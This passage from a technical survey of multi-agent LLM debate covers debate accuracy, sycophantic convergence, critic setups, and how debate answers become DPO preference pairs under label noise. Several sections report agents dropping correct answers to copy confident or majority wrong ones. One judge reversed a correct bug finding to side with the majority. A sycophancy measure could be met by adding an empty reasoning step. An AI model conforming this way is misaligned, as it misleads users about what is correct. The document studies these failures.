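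A right first answer doesn't help if the group abandons it during discussion. On 3 to 6 per cent of the questions in one set of maths problems, at least one OLMo agent had the right first answer but the vote was wrong. Discussion could have corrected these errors, but it left all four groups less accurate than a vote on their first answers.

### How agents abandon correct answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) looked for such losses in groups of three agents. The researchers combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten ways, from three copies of one model to one of each. The agents followed Du and colleagues' procedure for two rounds, on 100 questions per task with five random seeds. For each group, the researchers compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after the debate. The table gives accuracy before and after debate for six of the groups.

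| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

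On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 points. The smallest drops are well within the error bars, and the ten results are not independent because the groups were built from the same three models. Some of the drops on MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, are much harder to attribute to chance. The 12-point drop for the group of one Llama and two Mistrals is about five standard errors.

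On GSM8K, however, six of the ten groups improved. The three Mistrals scored 24.4 per cent on MMLU, which is about what guessing would achieve with four options per question. Part of the loss may therefore come from responses in which the scoring program could not find an answer.

Wynn and colleagues then counted how individual agents changed their answers. Agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. This is a particular problem for exploration, because usually only one agent has the rare right answer that debate is supposed to bring out.

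A weak partner seems to add to the risk. For example, a group of two Llamas and a Mistral lost accuracy on all three tasks. But in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, when a group combined a strong and a weak model, its answers moved towards those of the strong model, and the weak one did no serious harm. The prompts may explain some of this difference. Wynn and colleagues used Du's original wording, which only asks agents to use the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer.

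With that wording, small models in *Debate, Train, Evolve* also gained little from debate. The researchers read the debates and found that agents often dropped a right answer to copy a wrong but confident one, a behaviour the paper calls sycophancy. It reports a sycophancy rate of 0.28 for three copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. When two answers conflicted, agents also tended to favour the one with the longer explanation, even if its logic was weak.

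To reduce this sycophancy, they wrote a new prompt called Reflect-Critique-Refine. Each agent first states why its own answer could be wrong. It then criticises the reasoning of exactly two other agents, naming a specific flaw or a step it cannot verify. It may then change its answer, but only if it adds at least one new step of reasoning. The new prompt cut the average sycophancy rate on GSM-Plus from 0.28 to 0.13. Across eight models, it also improved the accuracy of three-agent debate over the original prompt, by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.7 on GSM-Plus and 0.7 on ARC-Challenge.

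The gains in accuracy are better evidence that the prompt works than the fall in sycophancy is. The researchers define the sycophancy rate in two ways, as the share of debates with a sycophantic round and as the share of agents that switch to a wrong answer "without adding new reasoning". Under the second definition, the prompt lowers the rate almost automatically, because an agent that copies a wrong answer and adds one empty step has followed the instructions and no longer counts as sycophantic. The prompt printed for maths problems also differs from the description. It asks agents to look for errors and defend or correct their answers, but it doesn't require two critiques or a new step.

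In a further test, Wynn and colleagues told agents they would receive a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise, and asked them to maximise the total. The agents abandoned correct answers about as often as they had without this instruction, and in many cases more often.

### Agreement without persuasion

Shu tested whether agents that agree after a debate have persuaded each other. Seven models from different companies judged whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then in three further rounds. In each of those rounds, each model saw the other six verdicts with a short extract of the reasoning behind each. Shu determined the true answers by running the code against a full set of tests.

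One round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent, and three rounds raised it to 99.3 per cent. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent. Among the 291 pieces of code that every judge assessed in every round, the number of unanimous but wrong verdicts rose from 8 to 22, and by the end every wrong verdict was unanimous.

Shu then repeated the first round of discussion with less information. These comparisons use the 280 pieces of code that had usable verdicts in every version of the experiment.

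| What each judge saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, before any second vote | 43.2% |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the rise in agreement occurred even when the judges saw nothing from each other. The reasons, which are supposed to make debate worthwhile, added only 4.3 points. But the displayed verdicts did affect which way judges moved. Judges who saw random verdicts and changed their minds moved towards the random majority about nine times out of ten. In one real debate, a judge that had correctly found a bug changed its verdict, writing "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

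The majority was right on about 92 per cent of the code, so a dissenter who joined it usually moved to the right verdict. Discussion did harm only when the majority was wrong, because it removed the dissent that would have signalled doubt.

In this sample, a split vote was only a weak warning that the majority was wrong. Shu points out that two-thirds of the panel's initial errors came with a split vote, but the judges had split on 61 per cent of the code. The majority was therefore wrong in about 9 per cent of the split votes and 7 per cent of the unanimous ones. A four-to-three vote was a much stronger warning. In the full set of 600 pieces of code, the majority was right on 65.3 per cent of those with a four-to-three vote and on 85.5 per cent of the rest. Four-to-three votes almost disappeared after one round of discussion.

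The sample also leaves out many of the hardest cases. More than half of the 600 pieces dropped out because at least one judge gave a response that Shu could not read as a verdict, and this happened more often when the judges disagreed. Most of the early failures involved a single model, and agreement rose just as sharply when Shu left that model out.

Agreement can take longer. In Zhao and colleagues' debates, the first exchange raised unanimity by only 5.6 points, and it took three rounds to pass 90 per cent. Shu's judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on finished code, while Zhao's agents solved the problems themselves, and a verdict may be easier to reverse than a worked solution. But in Shu's smaller test on maths problems, unanimity also rose quickly, from 73.8 to 97.2 per cent after one round. The speed of convergence may therefore vary between set-ups, but in both studies more than 95 per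 cent of groups eventually agreed.

### Tasks where a critic can check its objections

The mixed results on accuracy may depend on whether agents can tell a good objection from a bad one. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied this at Meta with data-cleaning tasks in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*. Their agents had fixed roles: a generator proposed an output, a critic challenged it, and the generator revised it, for up to three rounds. This differs from a debate among equals with a final vote, but in both setups an agent can mistakenly accept a bad objection.

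Debate improved the detection of errors in tables, as measured by F1 score, which is higher when a model finds more of the real errors and flags fewer correct cells. On 100 tables, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.191 alone and 0.465 with a critic. A vote among five independent attempts scored only 0.176. Debate used more than twice as many tokens as the vote, but adding more attempts to the vote would probably not have closed the gap, since three attempts had scored about the same as five.

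A gain after debate can come from better formatting instead of better judgement. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, initially seemed to benefit from debate as much as the first, but when it worked alone, the scoring program couldn't read the format of 87 of its 100 outputs. Stricter formatting instructions removed nearly all of debate's advantage.

The critic was less useful when the generator had to write a list of cleaning steps. With debate, the share of steps that referred to columns that existed fell by 1.6 to 15.5 percentage points across the four models tested. None of these drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a closer look at Claude's debates, the generator accepted 95 per cent of the critic's points, and about half of the steps added during debate had no basis in the data.

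Parmar and colleagues express the trade-off as a comparison between rescued and damaged outputs. Let $p_g$ be the probability that the generator's output is right, $p_c$ the probability that the critic judges it correctly, and $p_r$ the probability that the generator fixes an error once the critic has found it. Debate helps when

$$(1-p_g)\,p_c\,p_r \;>\; p_g\,(1-p_c).$$

The left side is the chance that debate repairs a wrong output, and the right side is the chance that it spoils a right one. For example, suppose a critic is right 80 per cent of the time and the generator fixes half of the errors the critic finds. If 20 per cent of the generator's outputs are right before debate, debate repairs 32 per cent of all outputs and spoils 4 per cent. If 90 per cent are right before debate, it repairs 4 per cent and spoils 18 per cent.

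The formula assumes that the generator gives up a right answer whenever the critic wrongly objects, so it overstates the damage for a generator that sometimes keeps its answer. The researchers say the formula predicts the direction of the effect on all nine of their task types. But for that comparison they rate the critic's accuracy only as "high" or "low", so they could have chosen the rating to fit the result.

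Their experiment with a code tool is more convincing. On the cleaning steps, a critic that could only write text lowered Claude's score from 81.4 to 74.3 per cent. A critic that could run code on the table brought it back to 81.7 per cent. When the generator also accepted only objections that cited evidence from the data, the score rose to 86.7 per cent. Claude did not improve when it used the same tool to check its own work.

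This may also help explain why Wynn and colleagues saw more improvements on arithmetic than on everyday knowledge. An agent can redo a disputed calculation, but it has no comparable way to check whether a worn-out product is better described as "falling apart" or "wearing out", so it may rely more on how confident the other agents are and how many of them agree.

### Which answers to keep as data

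The early rounds are the most valuable source of right answers for a developer who wants to train on debates. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, at least one agent was right on 85.3 per cent of the questions after the first exchange but on only 79.3 per cent after the last round. A project that saves only the final round therefore loses every right answer to at least 6 per cent of the questions. The agents have already written the earlier answers, so keeping them requires only extra storage.

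The prompt affects how many different answers remain at the end of a debate. Zhao and colleagues normally told agents to verify their answers against the others'. When they instead asked agents to compare solutions and revise if needed, at least one agent was still right in the last round on 81.6 per cent of questions, a higher share than with the usual prompt. Overall accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points between the two prompts.

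Agreement at the end of a debate is a poor guide to which answers are right. In the last round of those experiments, the agents were unanimous on 95.8 per cent of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 78.2 per cent. Even if the majority was wrong on every question where the agents still disagreed, at least 18 per cent of the unanimous answers must have been wrong. Because nearly every question ends in agreement, a developer can't use agreement to separate the reliable answers from the doubtful ones. The first vote is more useful because the agents have not yet influenced each other, although copies of one model can still share the same mistake.

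The errors that remain after debate are also harder to notice. Before discussion, the majority was wrong on 23.9 per cent of the questions, and on about a third of these at least one agent had the right answer. After five rounds, the majority was still wrong on 21.8 per cent, but on only about one in twenty of these did an agent disagree with the majority and give the right answer. On the rest, the final round contains no right answer that a developer could select for training, whatever method they used.

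## Turning debate answers into preference pairs

A debate produces several answers to one prompt, but DPO trains on pairs of answers. The pairing rule determines how many pairs a debate yields and how many of those are reversed, with the worse answer marked as chosen.

### Majority against minority answers

The simplest rule is to prefer the answer that most agents give, as Samanta and colleagues at Meta do in Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). Three copies of a model answer a problem and revise their answers once. A program extracts the final answers, and DPO then trains the model on every pairing of a majority response (chosen) with a minority response (rejected).

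Suppose agents A, B and C end a debate with the answers 42, 42 and 36. The majority answer is 42, so the debate yields two preference pairs, A over C and B over C. Both pairs are correct if the right answer is 42 and reversed if it is 36. If the right answer is 40, each pair ranks one wrong answer above another.

One of MACA's transcripts shows how a reversal happens. A car has used 4 gallons of fuel over 100 miles and its tank holds 12 gallons, so a full tank lasts 300 miles. One agent answered 300, but the other two answered 48, so 48 became the consensus. Under MACA's rule, the only correct solution would be the rejected answer in two pairs.

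A unanimous debate yields no pairs, because there is nothing to reject. If all three agents answer 42 when the right answer is 36, DPO never trains on the mistake. SFT would train on all three answers, because it doesn't require a rejected one. MACA's version of GRPO would also reinforce the mistake, because it stores the consensus answer and rewards new samples that match it.

MACA also discards debates that went well if they end in unanimity. In another transcript, the agents had to take 20 per cent off the price of a jacket and a pair of trousers. They first answered $156, $104 and $74, and after reading each other's work they all gave the correct $104. The discussion corrected two errors but produced no pairs, because MACA uses only the final round. A developer could recover two pairs by using the final consensus to label the first-round answers.

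The supply of pairs therefore depends on how often agents still disagree at the end. Before training, only 13.4 per cent of GSM8K debates among copies of Qwen-2B, a small model, ended unanimously. In Zhao and colleagues' debates, by contrast, only about 4 per cent of questions would still yield pairs after five rounds.

Too much disagreement is also a problem. In 45.6 per cent of the Qwen-2B debates, no two agents agreed, and MACA breaks such ties by choosing one answer at random as the preferred one. Suppose one of the three answers is right. One time in three, MACA chooses it and produces two correct pairs. Otherwise, MACA produces one reversed pair, in which the right answer is rejected, and one pair of wrong answers. On average, these debates yield as many reversed pairs as correct ones, so they add noise and no information about which answer is right. MACA's published algorithm does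 not exclude them.

### How often a split vote reverses the pair

A simple model gives the expected share of reversed pairs. Let three agents each be right with probability $p$, independently of one another, and let there be only two possible answers. A two-to-one split then has a right or a wrong majority with probability

$$P(\text{right majority}) = 3p^2(1-p), \qquad P(\text{wrong majority}) = 3p(1-p)^2.$$

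The reversal rate is the share of splits with a wrong majority:

$$\frac{3p(1-p)^2}{3p^2(1-p) + 3p(1-p)^2} = \frac{1-p}{p + (1-p)} = 1-p.$$

This result makes intuitive sense because two opposite votes in a two-to-one split cancel out, and the remaining vote is as reliable as a single agent's.

| Outcome | Pairs | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | None | 34.3% | 6.4% |
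| Two right, one wrong | Correct | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| One right, two wrong | Reversed | 18.9% | 43.2% |
| All three wrong | None | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| **Reversed share of splits** | | **30%** | **60%** |

With $p = 0.7$, the majority is right on 78.4 per cent of all problems but on only 70 per cent of those that produce pairs. A developer who measures the vote's accuracy on all problems will therefore underestimate the error rate in the training data.

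With more agents, it is possible to keep only the clearest votes. With five agents and $p = 0.7$, a three-to-two split produces a reversed pair 30 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a four-to-one split. Keeping the clearest votes helps only if the agents are right more often than not. With $p = 0.4$, a four-to-one split produces a reversed pair 77 per cent of the time.

The assumption of two possible answers suits yes-or-no questions, but wrong answers to a maths problem usually vary, so two agents are less likely to agree on the same one. If there are five equally likely wrong answers and $p$ is 0.4, a wrong majority faces a right dissenter in only 18 per cent of two-to-one splits. Both answers are wrong in another 22 per cent. The majority is right in the remaining 60 per cent, so a model that is usually wrong can still produce mostly correct pairs.

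Shared errors can raise the rate of reversed pairs again. Suppose every agent solves the easy half of the problems, and each agent solves the other half 40 per cent of the time, again with two possible answers. The average accuracy is 70 per cent, but the agents never disagree on the easy problems, so all the pairs come from the hard half, and 60 per cent of them are reversed. The harm comes from problems on which most of the agents, but not all, make the same mistake. If every agent makes it, the answer is unanimous and the problem produces no pairs.

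Discussion can create such a majority. In one of MACA's debates, the agents had to work out when a family should leave for the airport, and the right answer was 5 pm. They first said 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm. After reading the others' answers, the first agent switched to 9 pm. This turned a three-way tie into a wrong majority, which would reverse both pairs.

Zhao and colleagues' agents disagreed on 33.5 per cent of the questions before discussion. On 7.9 per cent of all questions, the group's answer was wrong although at least one agent had the right one, so about a quarter of the split votes would have produced reversed pairs. After five rounds, the agents disagreed on 4.2 per cent of the questions, and the group was wrong despite a correct agent on 1.1 per cent, which is again about a quarter of the splits. Discussion removed most of the splits, but the votes that remained split were no more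 reliable.

### The accuracy of MACA's chosen and rejected answers

Samanta and colleagues measured how often majority and minority answers were right, using 2,226 responses to 742 problems from several models and datasets. They compared choosing answers by majority with choosing them by the model's confidence, measured as the log-probability it gives its own response.

| Rule | Chosen side right | Rejected side right | Examples with a usable signal |
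|---|---|---|---|
| Majority against minority | 68.0% | 28.1% | 70.5% |
| High against low confidence | 51.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |

The 28.1 per cent is the best available estimate of MACA's reversal rate. When a minority response is right, the majority answer must be wrong because the two differ, so the right response becomes the rejected answer in a reversed pair. The estimate is close to what the simple model predicts for agents that are right 70 per cent of the time.

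The 28 per cent estimate is exact only if lone dissenters and losing responses in three-way ties are equally accurate, because a lone dissenter appears in two pairs and each losing response in a tie appears in only one. If responses without a readable answer count as wrong minority responses, the reversal rate among pairs with two readable answers is higher than 28 per cent. The figure is also an average, so a weak model on a hard dataset could have a much higher rate.

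The 68.0 per cent is harder to interpret, because Samanta and colleagues do not say whether it includes unanimous debates. If it covers only split votes, both answers were wrong in just 3.9 per cent of pairs, which would be surprisingly few for small models on maths problems. Suppose instead that it includes unanimous debates, that the 29.5 per cent of problems without a usable signal were all unanimous, that 90 per cent of those answers were right, and that every other vote was two to one. The majority would then have been right on only 54 per cent of the split votes, while 28 per cent would give reversed pairs and 18 per cent would contain no right answer.

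Confidence-based selection is an example of a general rule that pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. This rule can form a pair even when the agents are unanimous, but it may also pair two responses with the same answer when the agents disagree. If the answers are 42, 42 and 36, the two responses with 42 could have the highest and lowest scores, and the pair would leave out 36.

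The 33.2 per cent in the table may include pairs in which a right answer with a low score lost to another right answer, so it is not a reversal rate. If both accuracy figures cover the same pairs, they show only that the share of correct pairs exceeds the share of reversed pairs by 18.3 percentage points.

Agreement was clearly a better guide to correctness than confidence in this sample, but the advantage may be smaller than Samanta and colleagues suggest. They report a standardised difference in accuracy 6.5 times as large for the majority rule as for confidence. If every response counts as either right or wrong, the percentages in the table give a ratio of about 2.3. The comparison also covers only a model's confidence in its own text, so a separate reward model, like the one in the Stanford project, might do better or worse.

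### Preference trees labelled with known solutions

A developer who has a known solution for every problem doesn't need to rely on the vote. In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025) had a small student model, Mistral 7B, debate with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds. After each round, they compared every answer with the known solution. Agents with a wrong answer were given the solution and explained their mistake, while agents with a right answer wrote feedback for the others. The next round's prompt included the answers, explanations and feedback.

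The researchers turned these debates into what they call preference trees. The root of each tree is the prompt for one round, and its two branches are a correct and an incorrect response. A tree is therefore an ordinary preference pair with a long prompt, and their tree-structured DPO (T-DPO) applies the usual DPO loss to it. If three agents answer 42, 42 and 36 and the correct answer is 36, this method gives two pairs, each with 36 as the chosen answer and 42 as the rejected one.

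The trees come from every round, so early mistakes remain useful even if the agents later agree. Zhou and colleagues built 7,744 trees from 1,000 debates on MATH problems. All agents in a round receive the same prompt, as DPO's derivation requires. In MACA, by contrast, each agent sees only the other two agents' answers, so the chosen and rejected responses have different prompts, although the formula for MACA's loss uses a single prompt for both.

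One weakness is that the prompts for later rounds may reveal the solution, because they include text written by agents that had seen it. The student then practises choosing the right answer with hints it won't have when it works alone.

Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the correct responses and then trained it on the trees. The table shows the student's accuracy on MATH and on three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

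| Training | Computer science | Physics | Biology | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.49 | 18.46 | 48.95 | 8.02 | 23.98 |
| SFT on correct responses | 32.68 | 29.23 | 64.44 | 17.64 | 36.00 |
| SFT, then T-DPO | 33.17 | 34.77 | 67.36 | 17.32 | 38.16 |

Imitation accounts for 12.0 of the 14.2 points gained, and the preference pairs for the other 2.2. The 12 points may come more from the strong teachers than from the debate, since SFT on Claude's answers alone reached an average of 35.21. With T-DPO, the model answers one more of the 205 computer science questions correctly, and 18 more of the 325 physics questions. The physics gain is about 1.5 standard errors if the two results are independent.

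T-DPO slightly lowered the student's score on MATH. Zhou and colleagues suspected that Mistral was too weak to learn more, so they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same debates. Its score rose from 45.78 to 47.06 per cent after SFT and to 48.02 per cent after T-DPO. This fits their explanation, although the gain from T-DPO is only about one standard error.

These results support using debate as a source of training data when solutions are available. They don't show how well the agents could have labelled the pairs themselves.

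### Pairs that reward a useful turn

A criticism can be useful even if it contains no final answer. Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *ACC-Debate*, built pairs for this situation. Their debates have two agents, an actor that answers the question and a critic that comments on the answer. They value a turn $z$ by where it leads:

$$r(z) = P(\text{the final answer is right} \mid \text{the debate has reached turn } z).$$

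They estimate this probability by simulating how the debate continues. They generate three versions of each turn. In the natural version, the agent responds without guidance. For the other two, they prompt the agent once to support the right answer and once to support a wrong one. If the version guided towards the right answer raises $r$ by at least a set threshold, it becomes the chosen turn and the natural version becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, if the version guided towards a wrong answer lowers $r$ by at least the threshold, the natural version is chosen and the misleading one is rejected. If neither changes $r$ enough, they discard the example.

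For example, suppose the actor answers 42 when the right answer is 36. An agreeable critic accepts 42, and the debate reaches 36 in 20 per cent of the simulated continuations. A guided critic points out an arithmetic slip, and the share rises to 70 per cent. DPO then trains the critic to prefer the comment that points out the slip.

The labels depend on known solutions and on the quality of the simulation. If two turns each have a true 50 per cent chance of success and the developer simulates ten continuations of each, the estimated difference has a standard error of 22 points, so some pairs would reflect luck in the simulation. A chosen turn can also be poor, since a natural turn that usually leads to a wrong answer is still preferred to a misleading one that always does.

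Estornell and colleagues tested three models on five sets of questions. After one round of training, the actor and critic beat untrained debate in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 81 to 89 per cent. The exception was Gemma 2 2B on MMLU, which fell from 58 to 51 per cent. Part of the gain comes from the actor answering better even without useful criticism. But the critic probably learned something useful too, because on BoolQ a trained Llama critic raised an untrained actor's accuracy to 83 per cent.

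For their pairs of speeches, Arnesen and colleagues used a judge's opinion instead of a known solution. They estimated how confident the judge would be in the speaker's side after each speech, and used the difference to set a target probability:

$$P(\text{speech 1 is better}) = \sigma\bigl(\gamma\,(r_1 - r_2)\bigr),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the judge's confidences and $\gamma$ is a constant. Ordinary DPO pushes the margin up without limit, but with this target the loss is lowest at a margin of $\gamma(r_1-r_2)$. If $\gamma$ is 5, confidences of 90 and 50 per cent give a target margin of 2, while 52 and 50 per cent give only 0.1. A near-tie therefore has little effect on the model. Models trained with two variants of this method beat a model trained with ordinary DPO in 71 and 67 per cent of debates.

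The table shows how the rules would treat a debate that ends with 42, 42 and 36 when 36 is right.

| Rule | Source of the label | Resulting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority against minority (Samanta and colleagues) | The agents' vote | Two, both with 42 over 36 |
| Highest against lowest score | The model's confidence or another scorer | One, possibly with 42 over 42 |
| Preference trees (Zhou and colleagues) | The known solution | Two, both with 36 over 42 |
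| Useful turns (Estornell and colleagues) | The known solution and simulated continuations | Pairs for turns that move the debate towards or away from 36 |
| Ranked speeches (Arnesen and colleagues) | A judge model | Two speeches for the same answer, with the more persuasive one chosen |

### Where contradictory pairs come from

Two pairs can also contradict each other by ranking the same or equivalent answers in opposite orders. This can happen when agents debate the same problem more than once. They sample their answers at random, so a debate that ends 42, 42, 36 may end 36, 36, 42 the next time. Across the two debates, the majority rule gives two pairs that favour 42 and two that favour 36.

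In the simple model with two possible answers, if two debates on the same problem both end in a split, their majorities differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 42 per cent for $p = 0.7$ and 48 per cent for $p = 0.4$. A developer who repeats debates to get more data can avoid these contradictions by pooling the votes before forming pairs. In the example, the pooled vote is tied at three to three, so the developer could drop the problem.

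Contradictions can also arise when a program treats equivalent answers as different, as it does with "1/2" and "0.5" if it compares them as text. The fraction may then be the preferred answer in pairs from one debate, and the decimal in pairs from another. The same error can reverse a pair by splitting the vote. If three of five agents write the right answer as "1/2", "0.5" and "50%" and the other two both write "0.6", the wrong answer gets the most votes and is marked as preferred.

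MACA's standard program treats a response as having no answer unless the answer is inside a special box. Before training, 38.8 per cent of Qwen-2B's responses to CommonsenseQA contained a correct answer in a format that the program didn't accept. For Llama-3B the figure was 7.0 per cent. MACA's formula puts responses without a readable answer in the minority. If two responses give 42 in a box and a third says only "The answer is 42", the formula therefore produces two pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers are both 42. Such pairs can teach the model to use the required format, but they contain no information about the maths.

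Open-ended prompts pose a different problem because they have no single answer to extract. If three agents write essays on virtual reality in employee training, each essay will be different, so a majority vote can't select one. The methods of Zhou and Estornell don't apply either, since both need answers that are clearly right or wrong.

A judge can still compare the essays, but its standards may vary between comparisons. It might prefer essay A to B for detail, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity. Each verdict is reasonable on its own, but the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO assigns each answer a single score, and no set of scores can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

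Some contradictions reflect real differences in taste. If 60 per cent of readers prefer essay A and 40 per cent prefer B, a faithful dataset should contain pairs in both directions, in proportions that show how evenly readers are split. When a maths problem has one right answer, a pair that favours a wrong answer is a mistake. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the labels alone and needs to know what kind of prompt produced them.

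## What reversed and contradictory pairs do to preference tuning

DPO treats every label as correct, whether the pair records a fact, a matter of taste or a mistake. The harm from reversed pairs depends on how many there are and how they are distributed. Reversals scattered at random mostly weaken the training. If they are all in one kind of problem, the model learns to answer that kind wrongly. Errors in debate data tend to cluster in this way.

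### The best margin for a pair with mixed labels

Suppose the training data contain the same two answers many times, and a share $q$ of the labels rank answer A above answer B. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of A. The average loss and its slope are

$$L(m) = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad L'(m) = \sigma(m) - q.$$

The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which gives a best margin of

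$$m^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

| Share of labels for A | Best margin | Average push towards A at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.41 | −0.1 |

Two debates that reach opposite majorities on the same problem give $q = 0.5$, so their pairs cancel out and the best margin is zero. A zero margin leaves the model with the reference model's preference. In the earlier example of 17 × 6, the reference model gave the wrong answer about seven times the probability of the right one, and contradictory pairs would leave that ratio unchanged.

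In theory, DPO can tolerate a lot of noise. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.39 means that the log-probability of A has risen by 13.9 relative to that of B. The right answer to 17 × 6 started only 2 behind in log-probability. A margin of 0.2, which is the best margin when 55 per cent of the labels are right, would close that gap.

However, developers often stop training after one or two passes through the data, long before the model reaches the best margin, so the speed of learning also matters. The last column of the table shows the average push when training begins. With 80 per cent of the labels right, the model moves in the right direction at 60 per cent of the speed it would have with perfect labels, and this falls to 40 per cent when 70 per cent are right.

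Most pairs in a real dataset also appear only once. For a single pair, $q$ is either 1 or 0, and the loss keeps falling as the margin moves towards the label. Errors then average out only if the model treats similar prompts alike, so that correct labels on some prompts outweigh reversed labels on others. A large model that sees the data several times may instead memorise each wrong label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that neural networks learn general patterns first and fit noisy examples later.

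An experiment by Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, gives weak evidence that models memorise flipped labels. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with a known share of the labels flipped at random. They then measured how often the model preferred the better response in new, correctly labelled pairs. With no flips, a second pass through the data raised this accuracy from 64.7 to 66.7 per cent. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the second pass lowered it from 65.7 to 64.8 per cent. Memorisation would produce this drop, but the drop is less than one percentage point, and accuracy varied by about 0.4 points between training runs.

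### The weight of a pair that the model disagrees with

The gradient weight is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is now the margin in favour of the labelled answer. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at a margin of +2, a ratio of $e^2$, or about 7. This extra weight helps correct the model when the label is right, but when the label is wrong and the model is right, the mistake gets about seven times the weight of a correct pair that the model has already learned.

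If 10 of 100 similar pairs are reversed and the model favours the right answer in all 100 by a margin of 2, the 90 correct pairs push the margin up with a total weight of 90 × 0.119, or 10.7. The reversed pairs push it down with a weight of 10 × 0.881, or 8.8, so one-tenth of the data supplies 45 per cent of the total push. The two sides balance at a margin of 2.20, which is why the table gives that as the best margin for labels that are 90 per cent right.

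Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, observed this kind of concentration while training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on pairs of safer and less safe answers. They tracked the share of the gradient that came from the 30 per cent of pairs with the most influence in each batch. This share rose over three passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or fell. They call the problem gradient dominance.

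The measurements do not show that the dominant pairs had wrong labels. Even if every label were correct, the gradient would become more concentrated during training, because each pair's weight shrinks as the model learns it. The hard pairs then have most of the influence, and DPO cannot distinguish them from reversed pairs.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 maths pairs, 200 on each of five topics, and 200 of the labels are wrong, an error rate of 20 per cent. If the errors are spread evenly, every topic has 80 per cent correct labels, and the best margin for each is 1.39 in the right direction. If all the errors are instead on percentages, one of the five topics, the model receives correct labels on the other four and learns the wrong answers on percentages. The pairs on percentages don't contradict one another, so nothing within that topic would reveal the mistake.

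Luo and colleagues tested the difference in a simulation. In their model, the true preference between two answers is a weighted sum of features, and DPO must recover the weights from the labels. Errors can shrink all the weights, which makes the learned preference weaker, or change their proportions, which makes the learner prefer different answers. They measured the change in proportions as the angle between the true and learned weights.

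With clean labels, the angle was about 9 degrees. Over flip rates of 10 to 40 per cent, it averaged 22 degrees when the flips were random and 34 degrees when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, though the two simulations also used differently distributed features. The 22 degrees come from noise in a limited sample, so more data would reduce the angle. Systematic flips pull the weights in a particular direction, so more data with the same bias would not help. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, the angle reached 58 degrees, and none of the repaired versions of DPO tested did better than the plain one.

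Debate produces mostly systematic errors, because a majority vote reverses pairs on problems where most agents make the same mistake. Some errors are random, such as those from MACA's random choice of a winner when all three agents disagree.

A bias toward long answers, like the one agents showed in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, is another source of systematic error. If a vote or a judge has this bias, it reverses the pairs in which the wrong answer is longer. The model can then lower its loss by writing longer answers, and it may do so on every prompt, including those whose labels were all correct.

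### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers measure the harm by reversing a known share of labels in an existing dataset and training on the result. The table gives the win rate of plain DPO as a percentage.

| Model and data | Choice of flips | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, UltraFeedback | Random | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Pythia 2.8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Random | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | – |
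| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | By features | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | By features | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | By features | – | – | 62.9 | – | 56.1 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | By features | – | – | 45.8 | – | 35.4 |

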